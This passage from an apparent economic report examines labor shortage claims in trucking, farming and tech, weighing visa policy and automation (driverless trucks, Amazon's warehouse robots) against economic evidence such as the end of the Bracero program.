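Drivers do seem to have become scarcer in the past year. Costello told ATA's conference in October 2026 that the freight market's recovery was unlike any the industry had seen before, "all supply driven". *Why This Trucking Recovery Is Different* (Lockridge, 2026) reports that truckload volumes were flat through August and 8.6% below their 2022 peak. Freight rates were improving anyway, because fewer trucks and drivers were competing for loads.

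The federal government helped to bring this about. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Secretary Duffy Celebrates One Year of Delivering for American Truckers* (2026) reports these results as of May:

- Since June 2025, when the government restored strict enforcement of its English requirement, inspectors have taken more than 20,000 drivers off the road. Some may have since returned to work.
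- States have revoked more than 28,000 foreign drivers' licenses that the department considers illegally issued.
- The department has struck more than 6,800 training providers off its register, which could slow the arrival of replacements.

A rule in force since 16 March 2026 also limits new licenses for foreigners without permanent residence to holders of three kinds of visa, according to FreightWaves. Such licenses make up 5% of the national total, but analysts at the investment bank Stifel put their share in long-distance trucking at a little over 10%. Lockridge reported in December 2025 that the analysts expected the effect on capacity to grow through 2026. The US Postal Service had already seen the effect of losing these drivers when it told its contractors to stop using them. An official called the number of missed trips "astronomical", and the service dropped the ban, according to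 FreightWaves' *USPS tried to ban immigrant truck drivers*.

Duffy had predicted that American drivers would fill the gap. A year later, Lockridge described a shrinking pool of drivers, higher recruiting costs and renewed competition over pay in *Why Hiring Truck Drivers Is Getting Harder* (2026). In June, a senior J.B. Hunt executive had said of driver pay, "We're going to have to invest" (FleetOwner, *Driver pay is rising on fleet executives' watch lists*, 2026). By November, changes to driver pay had reached a four-year high, though wage growth was uneven (Shaver, *Driver pay changes hit a four-year high*, 2026).

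Carriers' complaints have also returned. In a recent survey, they ranked the driver shortage and turnover above the economy (Guthrie, 2026, *Driver shortage and turnover outpace economic concerns in 2026 Carrier Survey*). Driver problems are also prominent in ATRI's latest list of industry concerns (Fontana, 2026, *Focus on driver-related industry concerns*).

The shortage claim is therefore better founded in late 2026 than it was for most of the previous decades. Rates and pay are rising while freight volumes are flat, which points to a fall in supply, and official counts show the source of part of that fall. The scarcity is real, but it is recent and largely caused by government, so it does not show that the older claims were right. Its extent is also hard to judge. Rising costs drove some carriers out of business, but their drivers can work for other firms, and turnover tends to rise in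 any recovery because carriers hire more beginners and recruit experienced drivers from each other.

### Where driverless trucks arrived first

Aurora Innovation, a developer of self-driving trucks, began hauling freight without a driver between Dallas and Houston in April 2025. By early 2026 it had ten routes in Texas, New Mexico and Arizona, according to *Aurora Innovation Hits 250K Incident-Free Miles*. It had covered 440,000 miles by June, as Paxton (2026) reports in *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026*. Its rival Kodiak AI had 35 trucks hauling sand for drilling companies, with nobody in the cab, in the Permian Basin, an oil region of Texas and New Mexico.

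Aurora launched its second generation of driverless trucks in July 2026. The manufacturer Roush aims to be building them at a rate of 1,000 a year by the end of 2026, according to FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026). Aurora plans to have 200 driverless trucks at work by then, and the carrier Hirschbach Motor Lines signed a memorandum of understanding in April to add 500 in 2027 and 2028, according to *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 中财网.

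Aurora's first driverless deliveries came about 38 years after ATA's first shortage report, so the claim gave little help with timing. The claim was also at its weakest when those deliveries began in 2025. Trucking had too many trucks and drivers that year, and the shortage fell off ATRI's list. When ATA's estimate hit its record in 2021, the self-driving truck industry was in decline. Paxton calls the industry of the early 2020s a graveyard: Starsky Robotics and Locomation shut down, Waymo and Uber gave up their truck projects, and Kodiak turned from interstate highways to oilfield sand.

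The main obstacle was technical. A loaded truck needs much more room to stop than a car, so its sensors must detect hazards from farther away, and a mistake at highway speed can kill. Kodiak's timetable depends on its safety case, the evidence that its trucks can operate safely on long highway routes. The company considered it 84% complete in February 2026 and 93% complete at the end of August, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026), and planned to start driverless long-haul service by the end of the year.

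Aurora's early trucks did not save labor. Trucking Dive reports that in late 2025 Aurora had five trucks delivering freight, with an observer on board at the request of the truck maker Paccar, which was worried about prototype parts. A carrier badly short of drivers would have gained little from a truck that still needed someone in the cab.

Geography and rules did more than labor scarcity to determine where driverless trucking started. *The Most Polite Trucker in America Is a Driverless 18-Wheeler* (Fung, 2026) describes the road from Dallas to Houston as a busy 240-mile freight corridor through flat, straight country. California banned even the testing of heavy autonomous trucks until 28 April 2026, although Aurora and Kodiak are both based there. The state issued its first permits to the two companies in August, and it still requires a safety driver behind the wheel.

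The California branch of the Teamsters union had sued days earlier to overturn the new rules. The union argues that the state did not properly study the economic impact of driverless trucks and gave too little weight to the danger to other road users (Popa, 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*). Even in states that welcome these trucks, someone must normally set out warning devices around a broken-down truck, but a driverless truck has nobody aboard to do this. Paxton names this as a major issue in Aurora's expansion.

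ATA's claim did point to the right part of the industry, long-distance haulage. But long highway trips are attractive to automate whether or not drivers are scarce. Federal rules require a driver to rest after 11 hours at the wheel, while a machine can keep going. Aurora Innovation's 600-mile route from Fort Worth to El Paso takes a human ten hours at 60 miles an hour, nearly the whole allowance, so a driver continuing to Phoenix would have to stop for the night. Aurora says one of its trucks covered nearly 18,000 miles in a month, about twice the industry's usual pace. Long trips also keep drivers away from home, which encourages them to quit. Shortage claims and automation can therefore appear in the same part of the industry without one causing the other.

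Driverless trucks are also appealing because they use less fuel, and the price of diesel rose by 62% between late February and mid-October 2026. The increase came too late to influence the launch, but it may speed up orders.

Scarcity can also make driverless trucks more attractive to carriers by raising drivers' pay. Aurora aims to charge at least 85 cents a mile to customers who buy their own trucks and subscribe to its driving system. In 2023, according to ATRI figures in Commercial Carrier Journal, drivers' wages and benefits cost truckload carriers 66.7 cents a mile in fleets with fewer than 26 trucks and 99.9 cents in fleets with more than 1,000. Aurora's system would therefore save the largest fleets up to 15 cents a mile before the cost of its equipment. For the smallest fleets, it would cost more than drivers until driver pay rose by about 27%, unless the extra miles a driverless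 truck can run made up the difference. Higher pay would therefore extend the market from large carriers to smaller ones.

Some of this may already be happening. Hirschbach signed its memorandum a month after the new license rule took effect. But in late 2025, when carriers still had drivers to spare, Aurora had told investors that it would launch its second-generation trucks in 2026 to meet expected demand. Aurora also lost $270 million on revenue of $2 million in the second quarter of 2026, so for now its growth depends more on investors than on what carriers save in wages.

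There are still too few driverless trucks to relieve a shortage. If each does the work of two ordinary trucks, the 200 that Aurora plans for the end of 2026 will replace about 400 drivers. Even at 1,000 new trucks a year, it would take 14 years to make up for the 28,000 licenses that states have revoked.

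## How are shortage claims used to argue for immigration and for automation?

On 19 September 2025, US President Donald Trump imposed a $100,000 payment on new H-1B visas, the main route for foreign graduates into skilled jobs, and suggested that employers used them to replace Americans rather than fill shortages. But on 2 October, his Labor Department lowered the minimum pay for foreign farmworkers on H-2A visas because, it said, farms were running out of labor.

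If employers cannot find workers, a government can admit more, or the employers can automate. A decision that makes foreign workers more or less expensive to hire also changes the case for buying machines. Growers, hospitals, universities and technology firms mostly ask for visas. Companies that make robots and software recommend automation, and some politicians want to refuse the visas so that employers have to invest in it. Higher pay is a third remedy, but the people who make shortage claims seldom campaign for it.

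### How a claim becomes a legal input

Under the first American program for Mexican farmworkers, which began in 1917, employers had to pay the local wage and get the local employment office to certify that there were too few American workers, according to the Labor Department's 2025 farm wage rule (Federal Register, 2025). Many visa programs still combine a test of whether workers are available with a wage rule. Without the wage rule, an employer could create evidence of a shortage by offering too little pay.

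| Route | How a shortage enters the decision | Wage rule |
|---|---|---|
| H-1B (US, temporary, graduate jobs) | Most employers need not show one; Congress caps the yearly number | The local going rate, or what the firm pays similar staff if that is higher |
| Green card labor certification (US, permanent) | The employer advertises the job and reports that no qualified American was available | At least the local going rate |
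| Schedule A (US, permanent) | The Labor Department declares the shortage in advance, for nurses and physical therapists | At least the local going rate |
| H-2A (US, seasonal farm jobs) | The employer advertises at a set wage and fails to fill the jobs | A wage floor, which varies by state |
| Temporary Shortage List (UK, mid-skilled jobs) | Ministers choose occupations after expert advice | A national salary threshold |

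Shortage claims come up most in arguments about the H-1B visa, yet most employers can use it without first trying to hire an American. Congress caps new H-1Bs at 85,000 a year, though the cap doesn't apply to universities. Shortage claims therefore matter mainly when employers lobby for a higher cap.

Before sponsoring a worker for a green card, which gives permanent residence, most employers must advertise the job. In 2020 the Justice Department accused Facebook of deliberately making these advertisements fail. Facebook had kept the jobs off its careers website and asked applicants to apply by post. According to the department, 99.7% of the jobs attracted at most one American applicant, which on paper looked like a shortage, while similar jobs on the website typically attracted 100 or more. Facebook settled in 2021 for up to $14.25 million.

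Schedule A exempts employers from this step. It covers two shortage professions and people of exceptional ability in the sciences or arts. In December 2023 the Labor Department asked the public whether to add science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) occupations and, if so, how to measure a shortage.

Britain decides by occupation which jobs employers can fill with skilled workers from abroad. Since July 2025, most new skilled-worker visas have required a graduate-level job, but an interim Temporary Shortage List has let employers recruit abroad for some jobs below that level. The interim list is due to expire at the end of 2026, and the Migration Advisory Committee's recommendations concern what comes after it. Workers recruited through the list cannot bring their families, and industries that want jobs listed are expected to plan how they will recruit and train people in Britain.

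Shortage claims are harder to use for forecasting automation because a successful claim could delay it. When employers win visas by claiming a shortage, the new workers relieve some of the scarcity that might have led those employers to automate.

### A price on the claim

Trump's $100,000 H-1B payment requirement could have served as a rough test of how badly employers needed the workers. Spread over the three years of a first visa, the payment comes to about $33,000 a year. A firm that paid it would show that it valued the foreign worker at least that much more than its next best option, which might be an American at higher pay. The test would be unfair to a public hospital or university whose fixed budget might not cover the payment even in a severe shortage.

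Courts have largely prevented a test of the $100,000 H-1B visa fee's effects. The fee applied only to workers outside the United States, according to *Visa and immigration policy*, a guide from the American Institute of Physics (AIP). A federal court in Massachusetts ruled in June 2026 that it was an unlawful tax. *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling* (Raymond, 2026) reported that an appeals court refused in July to suspend that ruling.

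Trump extended the H-1B payment anyway, to 21 September 2027, according to The New Indian Express's *Trump extends H-1B fee amid push to restrict foreign hiring* (2026). On 30 September another court blocked it for breaching the rules on how agencies make policy, and the government has suspended it while the cases continue.

The Department of Homeland Security's *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026) proposes a replacement fee of $103,265 on every petition that counts toward the yearly cap. This would affect many more employers because it would also cover foreign students already in the country. AIP expects legal challenges because the law ties such fees to the cost of running the system.

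### A shortage as a reason to pay less

American farms can hire foreign workers on H-2A visas if they first fail to recruit Americans at a wage floor called the Adverse Effect Wage Rate. The floor is meant to keep foreign hiring from lowering American farmworkers' pay. In 2025 it ranged from about $15 an hour in southeastern states to $20 in California, according to *DOL Reduces Wages for H-2A Workers* from the Center for Immigration Studies, which favors less immigration.

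The Labor Department cut the farm wage floor in October 2025 and gave a labor shortage as the reason. It pointed first to immigration enforcement. Illegal border crossings had fallen 93% from their peak, and about 42% of crop workers surveyed in 2021 and 2022 were not authorized to work in the country. The department thought the remaining workers could not fill the gap, because only 3% followed the harvest from place to place and about 53% thought they could find a job outside farming within a month. The department called this a "structural, not cyclical, workforce crisis" and said the high wage floor discouraged farms from replacing illegal workers with legal ones.

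The department also used the claim to bring in the lower wages at once, without first inviting public comment. Agencies must normally invite comment before a rule takes effect, but they can skip this step if delay would do serious harm. The department cited the danger of food shortages.

The claimed scarcity is plausible because the government was itself reducing the supply of workers, as it did in trucking by taking away drivers' licenses. But the survey figures predate the crackdown, and the department's estimate that farms could lose 225,000 workers came from a study of the possible effects of mass deportation.

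The remedy is a lower wage, which makes farm work less attractive to Americans and so can only widen the shortage among them. It helps growers because many people abroad will still come at that wage. A government lawyer defending the rule conceded that "there aren't enough Americans to take these jobs", according to Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DOL issues interim final rule on Adverse Effect Wage Rate*. A spokesman for the United Farm Workers, a union, called the policy "Deport and Replace".

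*Immigration Crackdown Hurting Ag, Labor Dept. Concedes* (Farm Policy News, 2025) reported that farmworkers' pay was to fall by $1.12 to $3.18 an hour, depending on the state, saving employers $2.46 billion a year. That is roughly $6,600 for each of the about 371,000 workers affected. The cut also weakens the case for automation. A grower would want a machine that picks fruit for the equivalent of $17 an hour if the wage were $18, but not if it were $16.

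A federal court held the rule unlawful on 26 August 2026 but left it in force, because without it the program might have had no wage floor. The U.S. Department of Labor's *OFLC Announces Updates to Implementation of the H-2A Adverse Effect Wage Rate* (2026) warns employers that they may owe back pay. The department has until 30 December to replace the rule, or pay returns to the rates set under President Biden, according to Wallace's *Trump’s farmworker pay cut moved $2.5 billion a year* (2026).

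### Is there a STEM shortage?

Blank and Stigler devised their wage test in 1957 in response to an argument over whether there was a shortage of engineers. That argument has continued, and it now concerns software and computing, where most H-1B holders work.

Trump's September 2025 proclamation, *Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* (Federal Register, 2025), argues against a shortage. It reports that the number of foreign STEM workers more than doubled between 2000 and 2019, while total STEM employment grew by 44.5%. Among recent graduates, the unemployment rate was 6.1% for computer science majors and 7.5% for computer engineering majors, more than double the rates for biology and art history majors. The proclamation also cites a study in which entry-level H-1B workers cost 36% less than regular staff, as well as accounts from American workers who said they had to train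 their replacements.

Older research also gives little sign of a long, general shortage of STEM workers. In a 2013 study for the Economic Policy Institute, Hal Salzman, Daniel Kuehn and Lindsay Lowell found that American colleges produced two STEM graduates for every one hired into a STEM job, and that pay in information technology had hardly risen since the late 1990s.

Employers answer that graduates are not interchangeable. The US Chamber of Commerce and the Association of American Universities sued over the $100,000 payment, saying it would force them to hire fewer skilled people "for whom domestic replacements are not readily available". A new graduate who can write simple programs is no substitute for a specialist in chip design. The unemployment rate for all computer workers also partly supports the employers' argument. It rose from 1.98% in 2019 to 3.02% in 2025, according to the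 proclamation, but was still below the rate for all American workers.

There is also good evidence that foreign STEM workers benefit the economy. John Bound, Gaurav Khanna and Nicolas Morales found in 2017 that immigration in the 1990s raised the technology industry's output, lowered consumer prices and left Americans better off overall. They also estimated that without it, American computer scientists would have earned 2.6% to 5.1% more in 2001. The proclamation quotes the wage estimate but omits the benefits.

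Much of the dispute comes from treating that benefit as proof of a shortage. A country can gain from admitting a good engineer even if ten equally good ones are already looking for work there. Likewise, low pay for American programmers does not prove that the United States should admit fewer foreign ones.

*STEM crisis or STEM surplus? Yes and yes*, a 2015 article by Yi Xue and Richard Larson for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, found that too many people with doctorates were competing for university jobs while some parts of government and industry were short of specialists. Computing seems similarly split now. Press reports in 2025 described pay offers of more than $100 million to a few leading AI researchers, as one would expect in a shortage, but rising unemployment and widespread layoffs make a general shortage of computing workers unlikely.

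### Can AI replace migration?

Vice President JD Vance gave the best-known version of the argument that immigration holds back technology. In *Remarks by the Vice President at the American Dynamism Summit* (2025), he told technology investors on 18 March that cheap labor was "a crutch that inhibits innovation" and a drug to which too many American firms were addicted. He meant workers in factories abroad as well as migrants at home. In his argument, a firm that can cut costs by hiring cheaper people has less reason to invent a better method. A month later Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, took up Vance's argument about cheap labor in *Remarks by Director Kratsios at the Endless Frontiers Retreat* (2025).

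Vance said that productivity had stagnated in countries that imported a lot of cheap labor, such as Canada and Britain. He also mentioned the argument that higher minimum wages lead McDonald's to install more ordering kiosks. The kiosks illustrate how higher labor costs can lead companies to automate, but the comparison of countries is weak evidence. Productivity growth has been slow in most rich countries since the 2008 financial crisis, including Japan, which had admitted few migrants. Sudden changes in the supply of workers, such as the end of the Bracero program for Mexican farmworkers in 1964, give economists better tests.

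Vance's colleagues have not applied his argument consistently either. Less than seven months after the speech, the Labor Department made foreign farm labor cheaper. By Vance's reasoning, that should slow the invention of farm machinery.

British governments of both main parties have made similar statements. In its February 2020 plan for a new visa system, Boris Johnson's Conservative government said it wanted to move the economy "away from a reliance on cheap labour from Europe" and toward investment in technology and automation. In October 2021, when haulage firms were asking for foreign drivers, Johnson told his party that employers should not use immigration as an excuse for failing to invest in people and machinery. In May 2025 Keir Starmer, the Labour prime minister, said that parts of the economy seemed "almost addicted to importing cheap labour", though he wanted them to invest in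 the skills of people already in Britain rather than in machines.

Tony Danker, who then led the CBI, a British employers' group, replied to Johnson that higher wages without investment and productivity were "ultimately just a pathway for higher prices". A firm that can't get visas for workers may still lack the money for a machine, and for many jobs no suitable machine exists. The firm may then raise prices or do less business, as many German firms told KfW they would.

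At the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January 2026, Alex Karp, chief executive of the data-analysis company Palantir, instead predicted that countries would have plenty of work for their own citizens, above all for people who had trained in a trade. He said these trends "make it hard to imagine why we should have large-scale immigration" except for people with very specialized skills.

Reporters disagreed about what Palantir's CEO meant. Bloomberg's *Palantir CEO Says AI to Make Large-Scale Immigration Obsolete* (2026) took him to say that AI would displace so many jobs that countries would no longer need mass immigration. According to SiliconANGLE's *Palantir CEO says AI will eliminate the need for mass immigration* (2026), he expected AI to leave so many jobs available that immigration would be obsolete. The second reading is puzzling on its own, since plentiful jobs are usually an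 argument for admitting workers. The two readings are compatible if AI displaces office workers, who then take the manual jobs that migrants do now.

For this to happen, a laid-off accountant would have to be willing and able to become a welder or a care worker, probably after retraining and perhaps for less money. Some would, but employers say they hire migrants because too few citizens are willing to do these jobs at the current wage.

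If Karp is right, a list of shortage occupations mostly shows where AI will not land first. AI would first reach office jobs with plenty of applicants, and the people it displaced would later move into the shortage jobs.

### Who says machines only fill empty jobs?

The claim that robots and AI will take only the jobs nobody wants comes most often from companies that sell them. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips run many robots, said in March 2025 that by 2030 the world would be "at least 50 million workers short". That figure can't be checked because it isn't tied to particular jobs or a wage. Pedersen (2026), in *The factory floor ran out of people*, similarly argues that lasting labor shortages are pushing factories to combine AI with robots, and that no hiring strategy will fix them.

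Clayton Tomasino, who runs Scorpion Coatings, makes a more careful argument in *Small businesses can’t hire their way out of the labor shortage* (2026). His example is fitting film to car windows. A beginner normally has to learn measuring, marking and cutting before applying any film. With digital patterns and a cutting machine, the beginner can start applying film much sooner. Technology of this kind would ease a shortage by letting more people do the job, without replacing anyone.

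But his evidence of a shortage is poor. He notes that businesses with fewer than ten employees lost 292,000 jobs in 2025 and that revenue at small construction firms fell by an estimated 18%, but firms with less work normally need fewer people. He also reports that enrollment in two-year vocational programs has grown by about 20% since 2020, which should make recruits easier to find. His strongest figure is a projection that the American labor force will shrink by 1.3% between 2030 and 2040, which would be a future shortage.

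Governments of aging countries have more reason to claim labor shortages, and Japan's government bases both immigration and automation policy on them. In 2019 it opened a visa for "specified skilled workers" in fields such as elder care, farming and construction. A field qualifies only if it is still short of workers after trying to raise productivity and recruit within Japan, so in principle employers must try automation first. The government still raised the five-year limit on these workers from 345,150 to 820,000 in 2024.

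That year Japan also began subsidizing labor-saving equipment, such as serving and cleaning robots, for small firms short of staff. To qualify, a firm could cite long overtime, a failed job advertisement, or the loss of at least 5% of its staff through departures other than layoffs. Excluding layoffs was sensible, since a firm that has just dismissed workers can't credibly claim to be short of them. A shortage claim therefore has the same role in a subsidy application as in a visa application, and a firm that already wanted a robot has a reason to claim a shortage.

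Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, predicts that AI will cause a labor shortage, whereas shortages are usually presented as a reason to automate. *AI adoption will lead to labour shortages, says Bezos* (Tilo, 2026) reports that he told a technology conference in Paris in June 2026 that he "totally disagreed" with the idea that AI would make people redundant. He expects AI to help people identify more problems and carry out ideas that used to be too difficult, so employers will want more workers than they can find.

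Demand for labor could grow this way. In Arrow's model, though, a shortage lasts only while demand keeps rising faster than pay adjusts, so Bezos's prediction requires continued growth in jobs that AI cannot do. He named no occupation or date, so nobody can check the prediction, and he has an interest in it because he helps run an AI company. Meanwhile, Tilo reports that employers gave AI as the reason for 38,579 American job cuts announced in May 2026, 40% of that month's total, although some may have used AI as a respectable excuse for cuts they wanted anyway.

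### Amazon's warning and its robots

Amazon is a rare case where a company's internal labor shortage forecast and automation plans have both become public. In June 2022 the news site Recode published details of Amazon's internal research from mid-2021. The researchers warned that if Amazon carried on as usual, it would run out of available workers for its American warehouses by 2024. They expected the Phoenix area to run out by the end of 2021 and the Inland Empire, a warehouse region east of Los Angeles, a year later.

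The forecast counted people who lived near a warehouse and had incomes at which they might take the job. Amazon's high turnover caused much of the problem by quickly depleting this pool. According to Recode, the turnover rate was 123% in 2019 and 159% in 2020, compared with 46% and 59% across American transportation and warehousing.

Suppose 10,000 people near a warehouse would consider working there and none would come back after leaving. With 1,000 jobs and 150% turnover, the warehouse needs 1,500 recruits a year and would run out of people to hire in less than seven years. At 60% turnover, that would take almost 17 years.

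Amazon's researchers estimated that each extra dollar of hourly pay above $15 would add about 7% to the pool of potential recruits. In the example, the warehouse would go through 700 more people in less than six months. Halving turnover would make the whole pool last twice as long. Higher pay can also reduce turnover, so the 7% understates what a raise could do. The researchers also considered automation as a remedy.

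Amazon told Recode that the document was a draft testing one possible scenario, that nobody had used it to make decisions, and that hiring was going well in Phoenix, the Inland Empire and elsewhere. The company never publicly claimed a shortage, and in this response it denied having one. A researcher who collected only public claims would have missed the most specific labor shortage warning Amazon is known to have produced.

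In October 2025 *The New York Times* reported on a later set of internal documents. Amazon's automation team expected robots to let the company avoid hiring more than 160,000 people in the United States by 2027, saving about 30 cents on each item it packed and delivered. Executives had told the board in 2024 that they hoped to sell twice as many products by 2033 without expanding the American workforce, which would let Amazon avoid creating more than 600,000 jobs. The team's long-term goal was to automate 75% of operations.

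At a warehouse in Shreveport, Louisiana, about a thousand robots had let Amazon employ a quarter fewer people than it would have needed otherwise. The company planned to copy the design in about 40 places by the end of 2027, including some existing warehouses. One of these, near Atlanta, might end up with 1,200 fewer workers. Amazon expected to make the reduction through ordinary departures, which its high turnover makes easy.

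The documents also covered how to describe the plans, such as by saying "advanced technology" instead of "automation". Amazon replied that the documents were incomplete and reflected one team's view rather than its overall hiring strategy. It denied telling executives to avoid certain words and pointed out that it was hiring 250,000 people for the holiday season.

Amazon's fear of running out of recruits is consistent with its later plans to need fewer of them. A shortage may have strengthened the company's interest in robots, but it can't have started it, because Amazon bought Kiva Systems, a maker of warehouse robots, in 2012, nine years before the warning. The reported case for the later robots was also about savings per item, which would be attractive even with plenty of applicants.

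### Telling an explanation from an excuse

An employer's record is often more informative than its claim that a shortage is forcing it to recruit abroad or automate.

A firm that was short of workers and free to set wages should have raised pay, at least relative to similar employers. Amazon partly passes this test. Its average starting pay for warehouse jobs was more than $18 an hour in the autumn of 2021, and by September 2025 it reported average pay of more than $23. The two measures differ slightly, and inflation accounts for much of the increase. Growers who campaigned for a lower wage floor do worse on this test. One user of H-1B visas came close to conceding that higher pay would attract local workers when it warned shareholders that, without the visas, it might need local workers who "may only be available at higher wages". *Enhancing Program Integrity and Interagency Coordination*,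 an executive order (Trump, 2026), quotes the warning without naming the company.

A shortage claim is also weaker if the firm has been laying off people who do the same job. Since September 2026, the same order has required agencies handling H-1B applications to consider whether the employer laid off "similarly situated" American workers in the past year or plans to. The order also compares hundreds of thousands of visa requests by technology firms with at least 800,000 layoffs, but the comparison needs to be between similar jobs, because a company can have too many recruiters and too few chip designers. Amazon announced about 30,000 corporate job cuts between October 2025 and January 2026, but these reveal little about whether it can find people to pack boxes.

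The timing of an automation plan can also help show whether a shortage prompted it. If a firm ordered its robots before it had trouble hiring, the shortage cannot be the original reason, though the firm may have expected the trouble. If the robots would have paid for themselves at the wage the firm paid before the shortage, the firm had enough reason to buy them anyway.

A shortage claim can be a sign of automation even if workers are plentiful, because a company that has already decided to automate may cite a shortage when that sounds better than saving 30 cents an item. A sincere claim from a grower who wants visas may point the other way, because a grower who gets them has less need for a machine. What an employer asks for may therefore be a better clue to its plans than whether its shortage is real.

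## Does real scarcity of workers lead firms to automate?

Firms may automate because workers are scarce even if their public statements about shortages are unreliable. Economists can test this without employers' accounts by studying what firms did after a government sent workers home, a flood drove them away or the population aged.

The idea that scarce labor leads firms to mechanize is much older than AI. In 1962 the economic historian H. J. Habakkuk argued that American industry mechanized faster than British industry in the nineteenth century because American workers were scarcer and more expensive. Robert Allen has explained the Industrial Revolution similarly. The spinning jenny and the water frame reduced the labor needed to spin cotton. They spread quickly in Britain, where wages were high, but slowly in France and India, where wages were lower and the machines saved less money.

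Scarcity can also hold technology back, as Acemoglu points out in *When Does Labor Scarcity Encourage Innovation?* (2010). With fewer workers, fewer people can use a new tool, and high wages leave firms with less profit to spend on it. In the most common models of economic growth, these effects are strong enough that scarcity slows technological progress.

Acemoglu's answer is that the outcome depends on what a technology does to the value of an additional worker. Let G stand for output, L for the number of workers and θ for the level of technology. What matters is the sign of

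∂²G / ∂L∂θ

which is how much better technology changes the amount that one more worker adds to output. If it is negative, the technology replaces labor and scarcity speeds it up. If it is positive, the technology works alongside labor and scarcity slows it down. The expression settles the question because it can also be read the other way round, as how much one more worker changes the gain from better technology.

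San (2020), in *Labor Supply and Directed Technical Change*, gives the tomato harvester and fertilizer as examples of the two kinds of technology. With invented figures for a farm's harvest in tons, they might compare like this:

| | With 10 pickers | With 9 pickers | Added by the tenth picker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100 | 92 | 8 |
| Harvester | 112 | 107 | 5 |
| Fertilizer | 110 | 101.2 | 8.8 |

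With ten pickers, the harvester adds 12 tons and the fertilizer adds 10. If the farm loses a picker, the harvester adds 15 tons and the fertilizer only 9.2, so the farm has more reason to buy the harvester and less reason to buy the fertilizer.

AI can be either kind of technology. A program that handles customers' calls by itself resembles the harvester, while one that suggests answers to a human agent is more like the fertilizer. Acemoglu also shows that scarcity can speed up technological progress in some industries and slow it in others. He thinks Habakkuk may have been right about the nineteenth century even if the same reasoning fails today, since the long rise in wages suggests that much new technology makes workers more valuable.

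### When a machine pays for itself

For one firm deciding whether to buy a machine that already exists, the effect of scarcity is a matter of arithmetic. Each year, a post filled by people costs the firm

w + t × h + v × m

where w is the wage, t is the turnover rate, h is the cost of finding and training a replacement, v is the share of the year the post is empty, and m is the output the firm would lose if it were empty all year, net of the wage saved. A machine that can do the whole job is worth buying if it costs less than this per year, including its purchase price spread over its working life.

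A hypothetical firm pays a wage of $50,000 a year, has 90% annual turnover and spends $8,000 on each replacement. Its posts are empty for 5% of the year, and a full year's vacancy would cost it $40,000. Each post therefore costs $50,000 + 0.9 × $8,000 + 0.05 × $40,000 = $59,200 a year. A second firm with the same wage and replacement cost, but 15% turnover and no empty posts, spends $51,200 per post. A machine must be able to do the work to save either firm money, however low its price. If it can, a machine that costs $55,000 a year would save money only at the first firm, while one that costs $30,000 would save money at both.

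Staffing trouble therefore changes the decision only if the machine costs between $51,200 and $59,200. Software priced at a few thousand dollars a year would save both firms money if it could do the whole job, so adoption would depend mainly on whether it could.

Turnover accounts for $6,000 of the $8,000 difference between the two firms, and empty posts for the other $2,000. American truckload carriers can have turnover of around 90% even when recruits are plentiful. A firm that wrongly blames its turnover on a labor shortage may still have a good reason to automate.

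Real scarcity encourages automation mainly by raising wages. If it forced the low-turnover firm to raise wages by 10%, a post there would cost $56,200 and the $55,000 machine would be cheaper. But the firm might not buy a machine that lasts ten years if it expected the scarcity to last two years.

The calculation assumes that one machine does as much as one worker. *Demographics and Automation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2021) allows their output to differ. Under its rule, firms automate a task if the wage, divided by a worker's output relative to a machine's, is higher than the cost of the machine. A $50,000 worker who does as much as two machines effectively costs $25,000 for each machine's worth of work, so even the $30,000 machine would be more expensive.

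### What farms did without the braceros

The Bracero program let American farms hire Mexican workers seasonally, and by its later years it supplied almost half a million a year. The US government ended it on 31 December 1964, hoping to raise the pay and employment of American farmworkers. Some states had relied on braceros far more than others, so economists can compare what happened in those states with what happened elsewhere.

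In *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2017) measured each state's dependence on braceros by the Mexican share of its seasonal farm labor in 1955. The share was above 20% in six states, including California and Texas, and zero in many others. They calculated that losing the braceros should have raised farm wages in a typical high-dependence state by about 12% if farms had changed nothing about how they worked, and by about 3% if farms could only add more of the equipment they already used.

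After 1964, farms in the states that had lost many workers did not raise wages faster than farms in other states, and they did not hire more Americans.

Many tomato growers bought machines instead. Harvesters that roughly doubled each worker's output had been on sale since the late 1950s, but few growers had wanted them. California's growers, who had relied heavily on braceros, adopted them rapidly once the program ended. Ohio's growers, who were unaffected by the change, made no such shift. Clemens and colleagues also found suggestive signs of mechanization in cotton harvesting and in preparing sugar beet fields.

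For most other crops that relied on braceros, such as lettuce, strawberries and asparagus, no comparable machine existed. Clemens and colleagues tracked production of six of these crops and found a large, lasting relative decline in five. Farms short of workers automated if a machine was ready and otherwise harvested less.

In Congress, support for the bracero program collapsed only among representatives of states that did not use it, which suggests that growers did not stop defending it because machines had already replaced the workers. Unauthorized migrants also do not seem to have quickly replaced the braceros. More than 99.5% of the braceros who arrived in 1963 and 1964 registered their return to Mexico, and border arrests did not rise much in the next few years. The evidence on machines is thinner than the evidence on wages because it comes largely from one crop.

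The result also shows a weakness in Blank and Stigler's wage test. While some farms pick by hand and others by machine, wages cannot rise far, because a small increase leads more farms to switch to machines. Farm wages therefore did not reveal the sudden loss of hundreds of thousands of workers. Flat pay is good evidence against a shortage only if employers have no workable machine to use instead. If AI becomes able to do more jobs, the wage test will miss more real scarcity.

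### From buying machines to inventing them

Scarcity may also lead people to invent new machines. San tested this with the same event, comparing sixteen crops instead of states. In 1964 foreign workers did 55% of the seasonal work on lettuce but only 2% on tobacco. San searched the text of American harvesting and mowing patents from 1948 to 1985 and assigned each to the first crop it mentioned.

After the program ended, inventors produced 3.3% more patents a year for every additional percentage point of foreign labor a crop had used. The effect peaked after three or four years and lasted more than fifteen. It was stronger for tasks that needed a lot of labor, as one would expect if inventors were trying to replace workers.

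Invention might have sped up anyway for crops that used many braceros. To check, San used distance from the Mexican border as an *instrumental variable*, an outside source of variation that helps separate cause from correlation. Farms near the border hired more Mexicans, but being near the border should not by itself make invention speed up in 1965. Using only the differences in foreign labor that came from distance, San found a somewhat larger effect of 4.9% per percentage point.

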